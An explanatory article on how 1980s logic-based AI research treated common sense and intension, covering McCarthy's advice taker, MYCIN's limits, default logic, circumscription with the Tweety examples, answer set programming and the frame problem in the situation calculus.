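# Common sense and intension in artificial intelligence: two open problems of the 1980s and what has become of them

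## What did AI researchers of the 1980s mean by common sense and intension?

In artificial intelligence (AI), common sense means everyday knowledge and the ability to use it, above all to predict the effects of actions and events. Anyone who has it expects a dropped egg to break. Intension is a term from philosophy. The extension of an expression is what it refers to, and its intension is the concept or description through which it does so. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same extension, the planet Venus, but different intensions, so a person can know facts about the morning star without realizing that they are also true of the evening star.

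In the 1980s some researchers, many of them at or near Stanford University, tried to give computers everyday knowledge by writing it down in logic. John McCarthy, the central figure, had helped to found artificial intelligence in the 1950s and had given it its name. Michael Genesereth, who led Stanford's Logic Group, wrote the approach's standard textbook with Nils Nilsson, a colleague in computer science. Common sense was the larger of their two problems because it included nearly everything a child knows. Intension, which looked like a technicality about names, came up as soon as a program had to reason about people.

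### Facts as sentences

Knowledge representation is the study of how to write down knowledge so that a program can draw conclusions from it. It became a separate subfield during the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and has had its own conferences since 1989. Its main tool was first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects, their properties and their relations, with symbols for "all" and "some".

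A family is enough to show how this works. Davis (1990), in *Automating Common Sense*, the opening chapter of a textbook, used one with a James, a Soames and a Fleur in it. Suppose a program holds three facts and one rule:

```
parent(James, Soames)
parent(Soames, Fleur)
male(James)
∀x ∀y ∀z ( male(x) ∧ parent(x,y) ∧ parent(y,z) → grandfather(x,z) )
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". The program substitutes James for x, Soames for y and Fleur for z, finds that all three conditions hold, and adds `grandfather(James, Fleur)`, a fact that nobody had entered.

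A family tree stored as a diagram would answer the same question faster, but, as Davis pointed out, it can't store incomplete knowledge. For example, it can't record that Sarah is married to either Martin or Jimmy, which logic expresses in one line as `married(Sarah, Martin) ∨ married(Sarah, Jimmy)`, where ∨ means "or". Most of what people know about daily life is incomplete in some such way. They know that the kettle will boil soon, but not exactly when, or how much water is in it. The drawback of logic is that somebody has to choose the vocabulary. With only `parent`, `male`, `female` and `married`, a program can't state that James is an ancestor of Fleur without saying how many generations lie between them. It needs a new relation for that, with its own rules.

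### The advice taker

The plan to build a whole reasoning program this way dates from late 1958, when McCarthy proposed the "advice taker" at a symposium in Teddington, England. The program would hold its facts and goals as sentences, deduce from them what it should do, and then do it. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) contrasted this with ordinary programming, which consists of commands. He observed that we instruct people mostly by describing the situation and briefly saying what we want. He granted that commands run faster, but argued that descriptions work in almost any order, which makes afterthoughts easy to add, and that the instructor needs to know little about what is already in the machine.

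McCarthy's worked example was a trip to the airport. The speaker is at his desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. "At" is transitive, so whatever is at the desk is also at home. You can walk between any two points in a walkable place, and home is walkable. You can drive between any two points in a drivable place if you are in the car, and the county is drivable. Going somewhere results in being there. McCarthy added some premises that would serve for almost any problem. If an action is possible in one state of affairs and brings about another, it gets you from the first to the second. Two such steps can form a chain. If a two-step plan leads from how things are to something you want, you should do the first step. The program was to use about sixteen premises to deduce `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, or in English, "walk from the desk to the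 car."

Under the 1958 definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a "sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it knows and what people tell it. The emphasis was on drawing conclusions, and only the example involved actions.

In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Two of his objections still matter. He said the conclusion didn't follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, the traveler might cancel the flight, and the premises didn't include time, though the right decision depends on when the plane leaves. Making the argument sound, he said, would make it many orders of magnitude more complex. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few relevant to its problem.

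McCarthy replied to the first objection that the logic was meant to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises, and that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in an example this small. He thought that once they were solved there, adding complexity would be easy. He had only a sketch of an answer to the second objection, in which the program would file each fact under the kind of goal it served. He did explain why the premises had to be general. For n places in a county, there are n(n−1)/2 sentences of the form "one can drive from this place to that one". Nobody remembers all of them, so the machine should have to work them out too.

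Bar-Hillel's first objection has held up well. McCarthy was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1984. In *What is common sense?* (1988), the notes for his presidential address, which he was still adding to four years later, he remarked that the 1958 paper was "unfortunately not yet obsolete". It had proved hard to state the general facts of everyday life, even in English. Any general statement about the effects of an action turned out to have exceptions, including some that no one had thought of. McCarthy came close to conceding that the conceptual difficulty lay in the extra complexity.

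### Expert systems

In *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson (1984) described the exhibition hall at the convention where the 1984 address was given. Companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were showing some of the first commercial AI products there. The products of the day were expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field, usually as a long list of rules. Each rule specified a pattern and an action to carry out if the data matched that pattern.

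McCarthy often criticized MYCIN, a system that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Within that specialty, according to McCarthy (1983) in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, it outscored medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and matched the experts. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died well before then, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. If a user entered Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished, the system answered "unrecognized response".

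McCarthy traced such failures to the limited range of things the program could represent. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It didn't even represent patients in the full sense, since it never compared one patient with another. It also made no predictions. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what each treatment would do, but only their recommendations went into the program. Users therefore couldn't ask MYCIN when a patient might go home, or what would happen if they gave penicillin instead.

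McCarthy accepted that some programs, such as those that play chess, managed without common sense. He thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed it, because the physician using the program could supply what was missing. But he objected to rules as a way of storing knowledge. For example, a person who knows that colliding objects usually make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or infer from the silence after a car screeches that it did not hit anything. A rule captures only one of these uses, so each of the others needs its own rule.

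The notes for the 1984 address give a more everyday example. One could write a rule that if you want the salt at dinner, can't politely reach it, and someone else can, you say "please pass the salt". People behave as if they had such a rule. But if the neighbor speaks no English, a person will try French or find some other way to ask. In a later addition to *What is common sense?*, McCarthy observed that someone who knows the underlying facts can also hand over the salt when asked, or pass on a request meant for somebody farther down the table.

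McCarthy considered whether a program could reach common sense simply by being given a great many more rules. He called this "Feigenbaum's question", after Edward Feigenbaum, his Stanford colleague and the leading advocate of expert systems. His answer was no, "unless you cheat" by using the rules to program a better reasoning system, in which case you still have to design that system and write the knowledge in its language. Others were more willing to start writing the knowledge down. Cyc, the largest attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand, began in 1984. The research institute SRI, near Stanford, held a "Common Sense Summer" devoted to writing axioms for various parts of the everyday world, according to McCarthy's outline for its opening talk, *The blocks world and axiomatization of common sense* (1984).

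### Common sense as prediction

By this time McCarthy's definition had shifted toward action. In *Definition of common sense for Kay Mills* (1984), he distinguished common sense knowledge from common sense ability, which is the ability to use that knowledge, together with observation, to decide what to do. The most important facts, he wrote, seem to be those that "permit the prediction of the effects of events including actions". He put this more firmly in *Easy unsolved problems of AI* (1985), the notes for his talk at that year's international AI conference in Los Angeles. There he wrote that nothing in common sense is more fundamental than the knowledge "by which we predict the effects of events", and that actions are the most important events.

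The 1984 text gives the example of a driver who brakes when the car in front stops suddenly, following a rule learned long ago. But the driver also knows what will happen without braking, and one who thinks fast enough can weigh braking against swerving into the path of an oncoming car. Expert systems had rules of this kind but almost no knowledge of consequences. McCarthy added that this was deliberate, because rules are much easier to write, and a program that obeys rules is much easier to build than one that reasons from facts.

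The predictions he had in mind were rough. In a talk in Los Angeles, McCarthy (1985) asked what would happen if he spilled his glass of water. Everyone in the hall knew, without solving the equations of fluid flow, that the people in the balcony wouldn't get wet. We don't have the measurements those equations require, and couldn't finish the calculation in time to jump out of the way. He guessed that even with a supercomputer and superb cameras, it would take a couple of years' research to compute where the water would land. A useful formalism therefore has to express the vague information people actually have, a property he called epistemological adequacy. He also denied that people make such predictions just by running a simulation in their heads.

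Davis defined common sense more broadly, as the knowledge about the world "possessed by every schoolchild" together with the methods for making obvious inferences from it. He gave the example of a Beatrix Potter passage in which Peter Rabbit eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and soon afterwards drops half the onions. Five-year-olds understand this easily. According to Davis, the passage involves quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication. His book treats seven such domains separately, and purposive action is only one of them.

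The two definitions differ mostly in emphasis. McCarthy, like Davis, listed knowledge and belief among the things a program would need. His lists also included the relation between appearance and reality, as when one sees a trash can on its side and infers a dog. His version is useful because it suggests a test, which is to describe an action and ask what will happen, and Davis's because it makes clear that passing the test may take knowledge from anywhere. Davis also qualified the word "common". He wrote that nearly all the theories in his book came from twentieth-century people with a Western and mostly scientific education, and that some would have looked quite unnatural in other times and places. He added that the field had covered so little ground that, judging by its examples, the world might hold nothing but a few blocks, some electronic devices, three people, "an elephant, and a penguin".

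### Why a program that deals with people needs intensions

In most sentences only the extension matters. If Dr. Smith is the doctor on call tonight, and the doctor on call is in the building, then Smith is in the building. The two expressions can be swapped because they refer to the same person. First-order logic always allows such swaps, and "intension plays no role" in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*. Its designers mainly wanted to model reasoning in mathematics, where anyone may replace 1 + 4 with 2 + 3.

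Suppose a nurse knows that Smith is a specialist in tropical medicine, but hasn't seen tonight's rota and so doesn't know that Smith is the doctor on call. A program that swaps equals for equals will wrongly conclude that the nurse knows that the doctor on call is a specialist in tropical medicine. When a cholera patient arrives, the program will predict that the nurse will ring the doctor on call for expert advice, but the nurse has no reason to expect expertise there and may start phoning other hospitals. To predict what people will do, a program has to represent the descriptions under which they know things. It also has to represent extensions, because if the nurse does ring the doctor on call, Smith is the person who has to respond. Philosophers call a phrase such as "the nurse knows that ..." an opaque context, because swapping two names for the same thing inside it can make a true statement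 false.

The German logician Gottlob Frege had already drawn the distinction in 1892, calling the two sides sense and reference. Rudolf Carnap later supplied the words "intension" and "extension" and a mathematical reading of them. In Carnap's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an intension is in effect a function that takes a complete description of how things might be and returns the extension the expression would have in that case. "The doctor on call" returns Smith under one rota and Jones under another, while "Smith" returns Smith under all of them, so the two functions are different even though both return Smith tonight.

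McCarthy wanted programs to handle this, and his stock example concerned a telephone number. He wrote that any program that cooperates or competes with people must represent what they know, believe, want and intend. An advanced MYCIN might need to work out that Dr. Smith knows about cholera because he is a specialist in tropical medicine, or that a patient won't take a foul-tasting medicine unless he is convinced that he needs it. In *Notes for Barwise Logic and AI conference* (1985), McCarthy took an engineer's view, arguing that AI needed formalisms that worked in limited domains, not an eternal answer to "what is knowledge". One example was a formalism for stating what travel agents know and what is in the airline guide. He admitted that the existing formalisms were very modest.

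The last problem in McCarthy's Los Angeles talk concerned the United States law against conspiring to assault a federal officer. One lawyer argued that his client had conspired to assault a man without knowing that the man was an officer. Another possible defense is that the client wrongly believed his victim was an officer. The description "federal officer" fits the victim only in the first case and is in the plotter's mind only in the second. McCarthy added a case that no lawyer had yet tried, in which someone advertises a $5,000 reward for the scalp of any federal officer, so that there is no particular victim. He said that the builders of a prosecutor's database had better not have to think of all this beforehand, since philosophers had been producing such puzzles for 2,000 years and seemed able to go on for another 2,000. He hoped that a program could treat the law as unambiguous until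 somebody found an ambiguity.

### What to know and how to search

McCarthy divided the work of AI into two parts. He called the first epistemology, the philosophers' word for the theory of knowledge. It covers what facts about the world a program needs and how the program should express them. He called the second heuristics, meaning methods of search, such as ways to find the useful conclusions among the countless useless ones. In the airport example, the sixteen premises belong to epistemology, and retrieving them from a large memory belongs to heuristics.

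McCarthy thought that the epistemology should come first, and that doing things the other way round had hampered the field. *Notes for Barwise Logic and AI conference* attributes much of the trouble with search to formalisms that could not express "what every human knows (and many dogs)". His best illustration was coloring a map with four colors so that no two neighbors match. A simple program that tries out combinations can take very long to do this. But a country with three or fewer neighbors will always have a color to spare, so it can be left until last. Setting it aside leaves each of its neighbors with one fewer neighbor, so some of them may then qualify as well. On a map of the United States, California, Maine, Florida and North Dakota are set aside in the first round, and after four rounds McCarthy had only Kansas left. Thanks to this one simple fact, the states can then be colored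 in the reverse order without any search.

Map coloring is a good example, but perhaps too favorable a one, since it is a tidy puzzle with a known trick. McCarthy wrote in 1984 that the explosion of possibilities had not been an important difficulty in applying logic to common sense. A few years later, Davis judged general-purpose deduction programs too weak to work efficiently on theories as complex as those in his book. Researchers also disagreed on a more basic point. McCarthy held that nobody could program a kind of reasoning without first having a logical account of it, but many AI researchers saw no need for one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Programs that learn from data generally contain nothing that looks like logic.

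### The 1987 textbook

*Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Genesereth and Nilsson, 1987) sets out the logical approach for advanced students in thirteen chapters. Its table of contents is a fair guide to what followers of that approach thought mattered, and no heading contains "common sense" or "intension". By then researchers had divided both into narrower technical problems.

Two chapters near the end cover prediction and action. "State and Change" deals with states, actions and the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every such fact. "Planning" deals with how to string actions together to reach a goal. Intension is covered in "Knowledge and Belief", which has sections on nested beliefs (what one person believes about another's beliefs), group knowledge, "Knowing What Something Is" and how equality behaves inside statements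 about knowledge. Other chapters cover probability and programs that reason about their own reasoning, and the final chapter is about designing a complete agent. Learning from examples gets a single chapter, one of the shortest by number of sections.

Chapters three to five cover deduction, in which a proved conclusion still holds whatever else one learns. Chapter six covers non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

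## How can a program draw conclusions that a new fact may overturn?

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A proof depends only on the premises it uses, so it stays valid when others are added. This suits mathematics, where nothing we learn later about triangles will overturn Pythagoras's theorem.

A new fact can overturn an everyday conclusion. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) gives the example of a Professor Jones, who likes an espresso in the campus café after lunch. At one o'clock you conclude that she is there and go to find her. Then you see people leaving the building because of a fire alarm, and you drop the conclusion, although everything you knew about her habits is still true. A program that can only deduce cannot handle this well. It either never concludes that Jones is in the café, or assumes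 that she is there every day at one and reaches a contradiction when it learns of the alarm.

### The qualification problem

Writing the exceptions into the rules does not save deduction, because an action's success depends on more conditions than anyone can list. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy (1980) illustrated in *Circumscription* with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions the rule includes, somebody can think of another, and each addition makes the rule harder to apply, until it is almost impossible, since the program would have to prove every condition before the crossing.

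McCarthy also imagined giving someone the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. You object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and he answers that it doesn't exclude one either. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak, or that a sea monster may swallow it. His answers are infuriating but logically sound, because nothing in the puzzle, or in its translation into first-order logic, excludes any of these things.

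McCarthy argued against treating sea monsters as merely improbable. People settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of sea monsters, he said, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. He later added, in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985), a draft of a paper published the next year, that some assumptions aren't about frequency. If you hire someone to build a bird cage and he leaves off the top, you needn't pay him, even if you never told him that your bird could fly, because by convention you would have mentioned it if the bird couldn't. McCarthy's argument seems right, but it doesn't cover every case. By the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, programs that calculated with probabilities were clearly preferable for many kinds of uncertain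 reasoning.

### Reiter's default logic

Databases already used a crude non-monotonic rule, which treats whatever the program can't derive as false. If an airline's database lists no five o'clock flight from Chicago to Dallas, the program concludes that there is none, and it reverses that conclusion when someone enters one. The logician Raymond Reiter named this rule the closed-world assumption. It breaks down on the sort of incomplete knowledge that made logic attractive. Suppose a program is told only that Sarah is married to either Martin or Jimmy. It can't derive that she is married to Martin or that she is married to Jimmy, so it treats both as false, which contradicts what it was told.

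Reiter's more careful method was default logic, which Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, first circulated as a technical report and published in a journal in 1980. It adds a new kind of rule to first-order logic:

```
A : B1, ..., Bn
---------------
       C
```

If you believe A, and each of the B's is consistent with what you believe, you may conclude C. Usually there is just one B and it is the same as C. For example, Brewka and colleagues write "professors normally teach" like this:

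```
prof(x) : teaches(x)
--------------------
     teaches(x)
```

The word "consistent" makes the rule circular, because whether a default applies depends on everything else you end up believing, which depends on which defaults you applied. Reiter solved this by guessing a set of beliefs and then checking it. To check a guess, you start from only the known facts, apply every default whose A you have derived and whose B's don't clash with the guess, add all the logical consequences, and continue until nothing new appears. If you end up with exactly the set you guessed, it is an *extension*, a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given those facts and defaults.

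Suppose J is a professor and the default is that professors teach. A candidate that leaves open whether J teaches fails the check, because the default applies and adds that J teaches. A candidate in which J teaches passes, because the facts and the default produce that same candidate. Now suppose the program learns that J chairs the department and that chairs never teach. J's teaching is no longer consistent with the facts, so the default no longer applies. In the only extension, J does not teach, which replaces the earlier conclusion.

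It gets harder if chairs only *normally* don't teach (the symbol ¬ means "not"):

```
prof(J) : teaches(J)         chair(J) : ¬teaches(J)
--------------------         ----------------------
     teaches(J)                   ¬teaches(J)
```

There are four candidates to check. If the candidate leaves open whether J teaches, both defaults apply and the check produces more than the candidate contains. If the candidate includes both that J teaches and that J doesn't, it is inconsistent, so neither default applies and the check produces less. If J only teaches in the candidate, it blocks the default about chairs and allows the one about professors, so the check produces the same candidate. If J only doesn't teach, the candidate blocks the default about professors and allows the one about chairs, so the check again produces the same candidate. The program therefore has two extensions, one in which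 J is a typical professor and one in which J is a typical chair.

A skeptical program accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about J. A credulous program accepts anything that holds in at least one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the credulous style is useful for listing the options before choosing between them on other grounds, and the skeptical style for finding uncontested conclusions.

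### McCarthy's circumscription

McCarthy kept the ordinary rules of deduction and added an assumption: the only things with a certain property are those that must have it. His 1980 formula is:

```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))  →  ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))
```

Here A is everything the program knows, P is the property to minimize, and Φ is any property that might replace P. According to the formula, if the known facts would still be true with Φ in place of P, and everything that is Φ is also P, then everything that is P is also Φ. This means that no property narrower than P fits the facts.

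If a program is given the facts that A, B and C are blocks, it can try "is A, B or C" as Φ. The facts still hold, so it concludes that A, B and C are the only blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, that choice of Φ no longer fits the facts, and the program can no longer draw that conclusion. Circumscription also handles "either ... or". If the program is given only the fact that A or B is a block, it concludes that one of them is the only block, but not which one.

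A model is a complete arrangement of the world in which all the known facts are true. A model is minimal if nothing in it has the property P unnecessarily. The conclusions of circumscription are true in all the minimal models.

For everyday rules, McCarthy chose to minimize abnormality, written `ab`. This required a change to the method, because the 1980 version minimizes P while everything else stays fixed. If the list of things that fly is fixed, a bird that isn't on it has to count as abnormal, and minimizing `ab` can't lead to the conclusion that it flies. The later version lets other properties vary while `ab` is minimized. McCarthy also applied `ab` to *aspects* of a thing rather than to the thing itself, so an ostrich can be abnormal with regard to flying and still have feathers.

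### The dead bird

Birds entered the discussion as a challenge. In a 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the field and a long-standing critic of the logical approach, argued that logic couldn't handle the fact that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever else someone might think of. McCarthy's draft *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) took up the challenge. His solution for dead birds, which he set out in *Easy unsolved problems of AI*, works together with his general rule about birds:

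```
bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)
dead(x) → ab(aspect2(x))
dead(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect7(x)) → ¬flies(x)
```

(The last line in his notes has `bird` instead of `dead`, evidently a slip.) The numbers are only labels. Something abnormal in aspect 2 is an exception to the rule that birds fly, and something abnormal in aspect 7 is an exception to the rule that dead things don't. The middle line only stops the program from using the first line to conclude that a dead bird flies. The last line lets it conclude that the bird doesn't fly.

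Tell the program that Tweety is a bird. It minimizes `ab`, letting `flies` and `dead` vary and taking it as given which things are birds. Four of the possible arrangements matter:

| Tweety is | Abnormal in | Tweety flies | Knowing only that Tweety is a bird | After learning that Tweety is dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive | nothing | yes | **minimal model** | ruled out |
| alive | aspect 2 | no | possible, not minimal | ruled out |
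| dead | aspect 2 | no | possible, not minimal | **minimal model** |
| dead | aspects 2 and 7 | yes | possible, not minimal | possible, not minimal |

At first the program doesn't have to assume any abnormality, so it concludes that Tweety is alive and flies. Learning that Tweety is dead rules out both arrangements in which Tweety is alive. Aspect 2 now has to be abnormal, but aspect 7 doesn't, so the program concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. The last row describes a zombie. McCarthy wanted to allow zombies because a child who hears about them accepts them as one more exception.

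The program can reach the same result by working on the formula alone. The later version of circumscription, applied to these rules, is:

```
A(ab, flies, dead) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ ∀dead′
   [ A(ab′, flies′, dead′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z))
        →  ∀z (ab(z) ↔ ab′(z)) ]
```

The primed names are alternatives to the unprimed ones, as Φ was to P, and ↔ means "exactly when". After Tweety's death, let `ab′` be true only of Tweety's aspect 2, let `dead′` be true only of Tweety, and let `flies′` be true of every bird except Tweety. All three rules still hold, and they already imply that everything that is `ab′` is also `ab`. So `ab′` and `ab` coincide, aspect 7 is normal, and Tweety does not fly. McCarthy described choosing `flies′` as "wishful thinking", since you put in the fliers you want and check that they satisfy the rules. EKL, an interactive theorem prover, accepted his full proof of the corresponding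 result for ostriches.

The program's conclusions depend on what is allowed to vary. If `dead` had been fixed, the program would have had to allow for a dead Tweety and could not have concluded that Tweety flies. If too much varies, the program may conclude that ostriches don't exist, just because nobody has mentioned one. McCarthy proposed recording these choices in a separate "policy" database, which he admitted was somewhat unsatisfactory.

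### From flying to all activities

Dead birds also don't sing, eat or lay eggs, and writing separate rules for each would be tedious. But a black bird normally stays black when it dies, so death can't cancel everything. *Easy unsolved problems of AI* has a more general version, which McCarthy marked "From Vladimir", presumably meaning Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician who did much to develop circumscription:

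```
bird(x) ∧ activity(y) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x,y)) → does(x,y)
dead(x) ∧ activity(y) → ab(aspect2(x,y))
dead(x) ∧ activity(y) ∧ ¬ab(aspect7(x,y)) → ¬does(x,y)
activity(flying)
activity(singing)
```

An aspect now depends on both a creature and an activity. Death cancels flying and singing in the same way, but it doesn't cancel color, because being black isn't an activity. However, these rules also imply that birds do everything that counts as an activity. The next version therefore adds a condition that the activity is one that birds do. It lists flying and singing as things birds do, but formalizing only as an activity.

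McCarthy then asked how far a statement of an exception must specify what it is an exception *to*. The rule about death has to mention aspect 2, which belongs to the rule about birds, so whoever writes the facts about death needs to know how somebody else wrote the facts about birds. That is awkward for a database that many people are supposed to extend. Minsky's example of a bird with its feet set in concrete is harder still. Nobody stores facts about whether birds can fly with their feet in concrete, so a program has to use an understanding of how flight works to conclude that the bird can't fly. McCarthy left that case open.

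### Priorities and the cost of computing

Defaults often conflict. Reiter's best-known example was Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally aren't. Circumscription yields only that Nixon is an exception to one rule or the other. That seems reasonable, but in other cases people know which default should take precedence. Birds normally fly, but people conclude that penguins, which are birds, normally don't, because the rule about penguins is more specific. Lawyers have similar principles, such as preferring the later law or the one from the higher authority.

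McCarthy had hoped to avoid priorities by minimizing abnormality (`ab`) and letting everything else vary. Shortly before the deadline for his 1985 draft, he found a counterexample. Suppose that things don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1, that canaries fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3, and that Tweety is a canary. Tweety must then be abnormal in one of these aspects, but minimizing `ab` doesn't determine which, so the program can't decide whether Tweety flies. The remedy was to rank the aspects and minimize abnormality in the more important ones first, but McCarthy had no general method for stating the ranking. The Yale shooting problem, a puzzle about a loaded gun, soon showed that minimizing abnormality could also fail to predict the effects of actions correctly.

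Computing the conclusions is also harder than in ordinary logic. In first-order logic, a program that searches for long enough will find a proof of anything that follows, though it may search forever for something that doesn't. For default logic, no program can guarantee even that, because applying a default means establishing that something *can't* be proved. The problem becomes solvable in principle if the rules contain no variables, only a finite set of statements that are true or false. But Brewka and colleagues explain that even a machine that answered every question of ordinary logic in one step would still have to search for the right set of defaults, and that this search is as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The program also can't safely ignore defaults that look irrelevant. A single default can leave it with no extension if that default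 allows a conclusion provided that the conclusion's opposite is consistent. However, default logic can state some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly than ordinary logic can.

The later formula for circumscription ranges over all possible properties, which first-order logic doesn't allow. In many everyday cases, though, it reduces to a first-order formula, as Lifschitz proved for one broad class. McCarthy thought default logic had a worse problem in practice, because a program would have to construct models to check consistency, and in 1985 he knew of no program that did this.

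### Answer set programming

Such programs are now routine, and the main practical survivor of this work, answer set programming, depends on them. The user writes rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. The dead bird takes four lines:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- dead(X).
bird(tweety).
dead(tweety).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the fact is absent from the solution. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether a guessed set of facts is a solution, called an answer set. The test deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the guess contradicts, then removes the remaining `not` conditions. If the rules that are left yield exactly the guess, it is an answer set. This is Reiter's guess-and-check in a simpler language. Without the program's last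 line, the answer set includes the fact that Tweety flies. Adding that line makes Tweety abnormal, so the solver deletes the rule about flying and the answer set no longer includes that fact. A demonstration program on SWI-Prolog's website still uses the bird example, with a penguin called Sam, a wounded bird called John, and Tweety.

Most practical uses are further from common sense. *ASPaeroFlow* (2026) applies the technique to managing air traffic flow within the available capacity, and describes it as mature and in growing use outside universities. *EZASP* (2026), which is about making the technique easier to use, cites a nurse-scheduling system at the University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan. These are large puzzles with a fixed set of aircraft or nurses, because standard solvers begin by replacing each variable with every object it might stand for. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing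 its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this step prevents them from scaling to a large body of general knowledge. It favors a system called s(CASP), which skips the step and works backwards from a question. Researchers have used s(CASP) in chatbots and to look for gaps in the requirements for aircraft electronics.

Language models, neural networks trained to continue text, have recently taken over some of the rule writing. Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, collected 128 problems in plain English, some of them involving defaults. An AI agent solved all of them by writing answer set programs, running them and revising them based on the solver's output. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports that a similar loop achieved an average relative improvement of 52% over unaided language models, and had a substantial advantage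 over monotonic logics on problems with defaults and exceptions. The solver in these systems handles exceptions reliably, but only those that a person or a model has written down. If the program omits an unstated condition, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, the solver will solve the program as written rather than the intended problem.

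## How can a program work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone?

A sentence in ordinary logic is simply true or false. This is awkward for facts such as "the gun is loaded", which may be true at noon and false a minute later. To predict what an action will do, a program needs a way to record when a fact holds and a way to carry facts forward from one moment to the next. The first turned out to be easy, but researchers worked on the second for more than twenty years.

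### The situation calculus

The standard notation is the situation calculus, in which each action leads from one situation to the next. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined a situation as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program stores a few facts about it and deduces others. A fact that can change over time is called a fluent and takes the situation as an extra argument. For example, `raining(x,s)` means it is raining at place x in situation s. McCarthy and Hayes wrote `result(p,σ,s)` for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. If there is only one agent, we can omit the person and write `result(action, situation)`.

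Situations can be hypothetical. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Mr. Smith who is offered $250 for his car. Much about the situation in which he accepts is undetermined, including his state of mind and how soon he would get back to his office, but he can work out enough about it to turn the offer down.

Three blocks are enough to show how the notation works. Block A stands on block B, while B and C stand on the table. Something is clear if there is room to put a block on top of it, and S0 is the starting situation:

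```
on(A,B,S0)     on(B,Table,S0)     on(C,Table,S0)
clear(A,S0)    clear(C,S0)

clear(x,s) ∧ clear(y,s) ∧ x≠y  →  on(x, y, result(move(x,y), s))
clear(x,s) ∧ clear(y,s) ∧ x≠y ∧ on(x,z,s)
                               →  clear(z, result(move(x,y), s))
```

Both rules have the same preconditions: before the move, the two blocks must be different and both must be clear. The effects are on the right of the arrows. After the move, x is on y, and whatever x was on before is clear.

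Suppose the program's goal is a tower with B on A and A on C. Let S1 be the situation that would result from moving A onto C. The rules yield `on(A,C,S1)` and `clear(B,S1)`. The next step is to move B onto A, which requires both to be clear. The program can prove that B is clear, but not that A is. A was clear at the start and nobody has put anything on it, but `clear(A,S0)` is a fact about S0, and no rule carries it over to S1. The program also can't prove that B is still on the table.

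### The frame problem

One more rule gets the tower built:

```
clear(w,s) ∧ w≠y  →  clear(w, result(move(x,y), s))
```

This means that moving x onto y leaves everything that was clear still clear, except y. A rule like this, which states what an action does *not* change, is called a frame axiom. The trouble is that a program needs so many of them.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking in the phone book, or that the other person was still at home. They added both facts to the rule about looking up numbers, and admitted that the addition was "quite ad hoc". They called the general difficulty the frame problem. They observed that with n actions and m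 fluents, one might have to write down mn statements about what stays the same.

For 100 actions and 100 fluents, a program may need up to 10,000 axioms to state which actions leave which fluents unchanged. In their textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Brachman and Levesque (2003) double the figure because they count separate axioms for true facts staying true and false facts staying false. They list opening a door, making linguini, walking the dog and electing a new prime minister among the things that do not change an object's color. Few people would think to write such axioms down, and a program that had them all would still have to search through them whenever it made a prediction.

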